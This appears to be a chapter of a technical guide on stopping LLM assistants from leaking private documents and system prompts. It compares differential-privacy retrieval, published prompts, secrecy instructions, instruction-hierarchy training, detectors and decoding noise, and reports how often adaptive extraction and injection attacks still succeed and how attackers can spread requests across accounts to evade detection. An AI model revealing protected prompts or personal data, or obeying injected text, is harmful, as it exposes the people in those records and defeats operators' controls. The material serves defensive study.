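A permission filter gives a user all of a chunk or none of it, but some products need something in between. For example, a hospital might want an assistant to say which side effects patients usually report without revealing what any one patient reported. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee designed for this purpose, limits how much any single record can change a system's output.

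Let $D$ and $D'$ be two document stores that differ in one document, and let $M$ be a system that includes some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $E$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the main limit. Suppose an assistant would mention "nine months" 0.1% of the time if the store held some other document instead of the sick-pay letter. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, it may mention it at most 0.75% of the time when the store holds the letter. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula allows any probability up to 100%, so it no longer rules out this kind of leak.

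DP-KSA, which Tang, Wang and colleagues described in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (February 2026), keeps the documents away from the model that writes the final answer:

1. The system retrieves the documents closest to the question, 80 in the main experiments.
2. The model answers the question 80 times, each time with only one of the documents.
3. A program counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word or piece of a word.
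4. It ranks these by count and looks for a large gap between one count and the next. It adds random noise to this choice, so that no single document decides where the list ends.
5. It tests, again with noise, whether the gap is larger than 2. If so, it releases the words above the gap as keywords. If not, it releases none.
6. The model answers the question from the keywords alone, or from its own knowledge if there are none.

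The threshold is 2 because changing one document changes at most one of the 80 answers. That can lower one word's count by 1 and raise the next-highest count by 1, which closes a gap of 2. If the gap is larger, the top words stay the same whichever document changes.

In the sick-pay example, the word "three" might appear in 50 answers and "nine" in only one. The system would release "three" and withhold the colleague's nine months, even when one of the six asks about that letter. A method that hides what any single document contributes can't answer questions that depend on a single document, so it would be a poor replacement for the staff assistant's permission filter.

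Tang and colleagues tested DP-KSA on 100 questions from each of two public collections, with Wikipedia as the document store. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama 3.2 (3B), which measure how much its answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Question collection | No retrieval | DP-KSA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.67 | 22.55 at $\varepsilon = 2$; 25.18 at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
| TriviaQA | 55.12 | 56.92 at $\varepsilon = 5$ |

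These gains are modest, and with 100 questions some of the smaller ones could be due to chance. On Natural Questions at $\varepsilon = 1$, DP-KSA did no better, and sometimes worse, than a model without documents. Ordinary retrieval generally scored higher than DP-KSA on that collection, although a 32-billion-parameter model with DP-KSA nearly matched it at $\varepsilon = 3$. Most correct answers in these collections are one to four tokens long, which suits a method that passes on keywords. It would probably do much worse if the answer were a procedure with ten steps in a fixed order. The method also runs the model 81 times for each question.

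The guarantee covers only one answer. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, calculates that after 100 answers at $\varepsilon = 2$, the best general bound is about 192. The guarantee also applies to each document rather than each person. If a patient has 20 records, the general conversion multiplies $\varepsilon$ by up to 20, and a fact that recurs in many of them could become a keyword. Showing users the retrieved documents as sources voids the guarantee, because it reveals their text directly. The guarantee does not cover the system prompt or the model's training data.

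Other methods protect documents across many questions. *Private-RAG* (2025) gives each document a privacy budget and stops using the document once that budget runs out. In the strictest setting, where one use exhausts the budget, Zhang estimates that a document relevant to 1% of questions has a 50% chance of being unavailable after about 70 questions. For a document relevant to a quarter of questions, the figure is fewer than three. A company assistant would thus lose its most useful policies first. DP-SynRAG generates a synthetic document store once and uses it to answer every question. Its privacy guarantee doesn't weaken with use, but the answers lack any detail that the synthetic store omits.

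Many of these studies use $\varepsilon$ near 10, which allows a probability to grow about 22,000-fold. Zhang found no justification for that value based on an actual deployment. Such systems may still resist known attacks, but only tests can show that. In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) tested an earlier method, DPSparseVoteRAG. On web text, their attack obtained 358 items without protection, none at $\varepsilon = 1$, 79 at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 203 at $\varepsilon = 20$. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the model. On court cases, the F1 score fell from 97 to between 88 and 94 with Qwen3-4B, but to 44 or less with Llama3-1B.

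Yao and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation: multiplying all the vectors by the same secret random matrix before comparing them. Only 23 of the web items leaked, and the F1 score with Qwen3-4B was 95. However, the method has no formal guarantee and only changes which passages the system retrieves. Those passages still enter the context in full, so a different attack could extract more text than the ones in the study did.

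### Publishing the system prompt

Even after a company removes every secret from a system prompt, the model can still disclose the remaining text because it is in the model's context. The company can end the risk of unauthorized disclosure by publishing the prompt.

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. These prompts are for the companies' own chat products. Other companies that build on the same models write their own prompts and decide whether to publish them.

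Publishing a system prompt lets users see the rules that apply to them and lets researchers check a supposed leak against the original. It also stops developers from hiding secrets such as passwords in the prompt, since anyone could read them. But readers can't tell from the published text alone whether it matches what the model receives today. The company has to update the text with every change and say what it leaves out, such as tool descriptions.

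Publishing a system prompt mainly hurts companies whose prompt is most of their product, because competitors can then copy it legally far more easily. Attackers also learn the exact wording of the rules without having to extract it. That matters little if code enforces the important limits, but a company that relies on the model to enforce them should move them into code before publishing.

A company can publish its system prompt to its employees only. The staff assistant's owner could post the common part of the prompt on the wiki for its 400 employees and keep the guidance on dismissal letters in a separate part that only personnel staff receive. An employee who extracted the common part would then learn nothing new, and testers could spend their time on the retrieved documents.

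## Instructions, training and filters that try to stop the model repeating what it read

Some confidential text has to stay in the context. The six people who handle personnel files need answers drawn from those files, and a company whose product is its prompt has to include it in the context but may not want to publish it. An operator can still make the model less likely to repeat that text to the wrong person.

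Anyone who builds an application can add an instruction to the system prompt, choose a model with better training, or check questions and answers with a separate program. A company that runs a model on its own machines can also add learned vectors to the model's input or noise to its choice of words. Customers of a commercial model usually lack the access to do this.

### Secrecy instructions

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Yang and colleagues compared this with eight other defences on LeakBench, their test set of real system prompts, leak requests and ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how useful the ordinary answers were. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

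| Defence | What it does | Leakage (1 is best) | Usefulness (10 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | Tells the model not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Random insertion | Scatters irrelevant words around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated prefix | Puts a long, meaningless text before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Fake prompt | Adds a decoy for the attacker to find | 6.20 | 7.21 |
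| Only local lookup | Limits how much earlier text the model may quote | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks each answer and replaces suspicious ones | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with vectors added inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | Keeps the prompt and adds learned vectors after the secrecy instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

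An average of 6.14 could mean that most attacks recovered part of the prompt, or that 57% recovered all of it and the rest recovered nothing. Of the four variants that only add text, two did slightly better than a plain instruction and two did worse. Yang and colleagues think these variants protect so little because researchers designed them to stop earlier, more explicit requests.

The wording of a secrecy instruction affects how often a model leaks. Sahu and colleagues had another model rewrite each instruction as explicit rules to never reveal any part of the secret, refuse requests that would expose it in another form, and put secrecy above a user's formatting wishes. With the most effective request format, 44 of GPT-4.1-mini's 46 prompts leaked before the rewrite and 29 leaked after it. The number fell from 29 to 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 41 to 30 for Llama 3 8B, whose leakage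 rose slightly in three of the 13 formats.

Sahu and colleagues did not test ordinary questions, so the new rules may also have made the models refuse some of those. One rule in their published example forbids the model even to acknowledge that the secret exists. This is sensible for a password, but if the staff assistant couldn't acknowledge its rule about individual employees, it couldn't explain why it won't say when a colleague is back.

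### Instruction-hierarchy training

A secrecy instruction works only if the model ranks it above the user's request. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to do this. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples to answer as if it had never read lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, and its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. However, Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who tested that model in July 2024 and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

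Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer version of this training at OpenAI. They state the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the possible answers. Let $B_0$ be all possible answers, and let $C_i$ be the answers that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, starting with the highest-ranked role. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer is in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

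Suppose the staff assistant's system prompt forbids it to name individual employees. The model can follow that instruction and still answer in Spanish if a user asks it to. But if the user asks which colleague received nine months of sick pay, the model can't answer without naming an employee, so it should ignore the request.

The rule protects only information that a higher-ranked instruction covers. If the system prompt doesn't mention individual employees, naming the colleague breaks no instruction, so even a perfectly trained model may do it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise counts prompt extraction as a hierarchy failure when the model's behaviour violates a higher-ranked instruction.

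Each training task combines a high-ranked instruction, such as a rule to keep a PIN secret, with a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. An attacking model writes a conflicting message, tests it on the model in training and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times and is adjusted according to the program's scores. Some tasks include a password that isn't secret, and a refusal in those tasks counts as a failure. Without them, the model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password.

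Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. When people adapted their attacks, the share of answers that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 63.8% before training to 88.2% after it, so about one attempt in eight still worked. On Tensor Trust, a test based on a game about protecting a secret, the share rose from 76% to 91% for rules set by the developer.

The training lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older model o1 from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which is accurate for the science and mathematics scores in the same list but not for these two.

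*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the hierarchy brittle in commercial models, based on evaluations from 2024 and 2025. More recent results are better. In August 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 system card, its public account of how it tested the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of automated direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in material that agents processed succeeded more often, at 2.94% to 3.77% across three models. These tests cover injection in general, but their results are consistent with the audit by Serpa and colleagues, which obtained no code from any of the GPT-5.6 models it listed.

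Even at a success rate of 0.05%, 1,000 independent direct attempts would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. The earlier example of the planted wiki page assumed that the staff assistant's model would follow the instruction in four of ten contexts. At a rate of 3.77%, the expected number would be about 0.4, though OpenAI measured that rate on agents and a text-only assistant might differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same caution applies here.

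### Detectors that check the question

An input detector classifies a user's message before the model reads it. Many products already use one against prompt injection, but these detectors may be poor at catching leak requests. Yang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, a leading injection detector, on LeakBench's 600 leak requests, and it flagged only 38.3% of them. Its developers built it to catch messages that push the model into a different task, and a request to repeat earlier text may not count as one.

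Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard, published in October 2026, specifically for prompt leaks. It first scores each message separately and blocks any that score above 0.8 for risk. It also links similar messages within a session, because attackers often rephrase the same request. Each group of linked messages has a score

$$s = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between two linked messages. Once a group reaches 30 messages, AdvGuard checks whether its score is a statistical outlier. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session.

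In tests with one hostile message for every nine ordinary ones, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the hostile messages and flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message. Of two general-purpose detectors, PromptGuard caught only about 35% of the messages from one automated attack, and LLM Guard about 72%. In a test on four open models, with two automated attacks that adapted to the responses, placing AdvGuard in front of the models cut the share of attacks that reproduced the prompt from 74–98% to 1–9%.

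AdvGuard's analysis of linked messages needs a long session, but most of the models in Serpa and colleagues' audit revealed their code after a single message. AdvGuard has only its first stage to stop such a short attack. That stage caught at least 95% of hostile messages in one set of tests, but only 69% in another that mixed them with real conversations. An attacker could also spread messages over several accounts. AdvGuard's test messages were all in English, whereas 170 of the 300 codes in the audit came from requests that involved another language.

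The study's F1 scores also look too high for the mix of messages it describes. In one test, AdvGuard caught 99.95% of the hostile messages and flagged 3.4% of the ordinary ones. With one hostile message in ten, those rates give an F1 score of about 87%, but the study reports 98%.

### One million queries with 100 hostile ones

In real use, far fewer than one message in ten is likely to be hostile, and this greatly affects how useful a detector is. Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of hostile queries and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones ($999{,}900 \times 0.01$).

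The share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of queries that are hostile, $r$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. Here it comes to 0.94%, or fewer than one alert in 100. Staff who spent two minutes on each alert would need about 336 hours to review them all. If the detector blocked queries automatically, it would refuse about 10,000 honest questions and still let five hostile ones through.

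For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. A test with no false alarms in 10,000 ordinary queries could not establish this, because the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million queries.

Counting alerts by account is more practical. Suppose 100,000 ordinary users send ten queries each, and staff review only accounts with at least three alerts. If false alarms are independent, staff would review about 11 honest accounts, plus almost certainly anyone who had sent 20 hostile messages. In practice, false alarms would cluster on some accounts, such as those of employees whose job is writing prompts. Staff would also miss an attacker who needs only one message, and would usually catch persistent attackers only after some of their messages had reached the model.

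### Checks on the answer

An output check runs after the model has written its answer but before the user receives it. The simplest version compares the answer with the protected text. This takes little compute and catches exact copies of text such as a password, but often misses paraphrases. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, this kind of filter cut the share of attacks that leaked text verbatim from 74–98% to 9–33%. But the answers still scored 0.33–0.63 for similarity in meaning to the prompt, on a scale where 1 means the same, compared with 0.81–0.99 without a defence.

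PromptKeeper uses a statistical test instead. It calculates the average log-probability of an answer's $T$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t),$$

and compares it with the usual range for ordinary answers. If the value is far outside that range, PromptKeeper generates a new answer using a dummy system prompt.

On LeakBench, PromptKeeper reduced leakage to about 2.5 on two of the three models, but only to 5.85 on Llama-3.1-8B. It also lowered the usefulness of ordinary answers to between 3.99 and 5.57. Yang and colleagues explain that the method relies on ordinary answers having similar average probabilities. These probabilities vary much more for answers to open-ended questions, so PromptKeeper wrongly flags many of those answers as leaks.

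Nayan and colleagues found PromptKeeper far more effective, with verbatim leaks in at most 3% of attacks. They used different models from LeakBench and only two attack methods, which may explain part of the difference. For PromptKeeper they measured only leakage, and a check that replaced almost every answer would do very well on that measure. The LeakBench result is more useful to an operator because it includes the effect on ordinary users.

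Many chat windows show each word as the model produces it, so a user could read a secret before an output check finishes. To prevent this, the application has to hold back the whole answer, or at least the latest part of it.

### Learned vectors in place of words, or beside them

Text enters a model as one vector per token. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors learned directly in training, so they need not correspond to any words. PromptObfuscation trains a soft prompt to make the model behave as it would with the system prompt, and the company then leaves the original text out of the input. SysVec does something similar with vectors added to the model's middle layers.

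Both methods keep leakage close to the minimum of 1 on Llama-3.1-8B because the context no longer contains text to copy. However, they learn the prompt's effects from a limited set of example questions, so the replacement could lose a rule that rarely matters, such as sending grievances to an outside law firm, because it might not affect any of the examples. This probably explains much of the gap in usefulness between SysVec, which scores 4.36, and the text-only defences, which score more than 7.

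AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, keeps the system prompt as text and adds eight soft tokens after the secrecy instruction. Yang and colleagues designed it to counter the shift of attention from the secrecy rule to the user's request that they had observed in successful attacks. The instruction includes a fixed refusal sentence. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the soft tokens, to minimise

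$$\lambda_t L_t + \lambda_b L_b + \lambda_u L_u,$$

where each $\lambda$ sets the weight of one goal:

- $L_t$ is the average of $-\log(A_{\text{def}}/A_{\text{usr}})$ over ordinary questions. It falls when the first token of the answer places more attention on the secrecy instruction and less on the user's message.
- $L_b$ falls as the model becomes more likely to answer hostile requests with the refusal sentence.
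- $L_u$ measures how far the model's word probabilities for ordinary questions depart from those without the defence.

Training without $L_u$ made the model write incoherent answers. With all three terms, training needed only 200 general questions and 20 hostile requests, and took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end processor. The two methods that replace the prompt took 12 to 39 minutes.

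AREA had the best balance of secrecy and usefulness on all three models. On the other two, its leakage scores were 1.57 and 2.06. Its usefulness scores were 6.53 and 6.27, compared with 7.29 and 6.64 for the secrecy instruction alone. AREA also kept its advantage on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Three agents built on a 30-billion-parameter model performed their normal functions about as well with AREA as without a defence. PromptObfuscation damaged the performance of the agent with complex rules and the agent that retrieved documents.

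Yang and colleagues then attacked AREA with a program that revised its requests over many rounds. In the hardest version, the program chose the best requests by comparing their results with the original prompt, which a real attacker doesn't have. After 90 rounds, the answers' similarity in meaning to the prompt had reached about 0.67, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for undefended models in a separate test. Most of the leaks were paraphrases or general descriptions. Reducing the weight on usefulness restored some of the protection. Although this is a worst case, it shows that AREA's low average scores don't hold for every attacker.

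AREA also needs new training for each system prompt, so a company that revises its prompt every week would have to repeat the training each time. It protects the system prompt, which stays the same between questions. Yang and colleagues did not test whether it would stop the model repeating retrieved documents, which change with every question and which the model is supposed to use.

### Noise in the choice of words

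Wang and colleagues first published privacy-aware decoding in 2025 as a way to make a model less likely to continue copying a passage from a retrieved document. A model scores every possible token before choosing the next one. The method limits the overall size of these scores and adds random noise to them. It adds very little noise where the model is confident and more where it is uncertain, especially near the start of an answer.

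The researchers sent 250 extraction requests to each system, which retrieved 750 passages in total. The table shows how many of these passages the answers repeated verbatim, and it includes results for a version that added the same amount of noise everywhere.

| Documents and model | No protection | Uniform noise | Privacy-aware decoding | Reduction from no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic, Pythia-6.9B | 167 | 112 | 107 | 36% |
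| HealthCareMagic, Llama2-7B | 167 | 125 | 120 | 28% |
| iCliniq, Pythia-6.9B | 99 | 81 | 76 | 23% |
| iCliniq, Llama2-7B | 173 | 95 | 85 | 51% |
| Enron emails, Pythia-6.9B | 117 | 111 | 110 | 6% |
| Enron emails, Llama2-7B | 226 | 162 | 158 | 30% |

Most of the benefit came from the noise itself. Choosing where to add it prevented at most ten more repetitions. This may be partly because a model copying a passage often assigns a high probability to one next word, so the method adds little noise while the model is copying.

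More noise gives better protection. On Llama2-7B, multiplying the noise by ten cut the number of requests that caused verbatim leaks from 227 to 68. The strictest privacy settings stopped all leakage but made the answers unusable. At moderate settings, Wang and colleagues judge quality by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model, calculated on the answers to extraction requests. But a fluent answer can still be wrong, and perplexity might barely change if noise turned "three months" into "six months" in an answer about sick pay.

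The method also reports a privacy cost based on differential privacy. For each token that receives the larger noise, the cost is at most

$$\frac{2 \alpha C^2}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $C$ is the limit on the size of the scores, $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise and $\alpha$ is a setting of the accounting method. Doubling the noise therefore cuts the cost to a quarter. However, the method chooses $\sigma_t$ by looking at scores that already depend on the private documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the total therefore describes the noise actually added and is not a worst-case guarantee. Tokens with little noise have no formal protection at all.

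### Lower risk without access control

These safeguards are easiest to justify when a leak would do little harm and most users are only curious. A secrecy instruction takes almost no effort to add. Current models with good instruction-hierarchy training resist most published extraction requests, so an attacker needs more time and leaves more evidence in the logs. If a system prompt contains no secrets, these safeguards may be all the protection a company needs.

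But an access control has to decide whether a particular person may read a particular item, and none of these safeguards, as tested, uses information about who is asking or what they may read. An employee's sincere question about sick pay contains nothing for an input detector to flag. A model trained to follow an instruction hierarchy has no conflict to resolve unless the system prompt contains a relevant rule. A strict output check could remove colleagues' names from every answer, but the six people who need those names would lose them too. The developers could tell the model or the check who is asking, but one of them would still have to recognise every paraphrase of the letter. A permission filter avoids that problem by leaving the letter out of the context.

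Adding safeguards can help less than expected because the same request may defeat several of them. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three fail on the same attacks, 10% get through. The second figure may be closer to the truth against a persistent attacker, who keeps the requests that work and drops the rest. A company that combines safeguards should therefore test them together, with testers who can adapt their attacks, and measure in the same test how many ordinary questions still get a useful answer.
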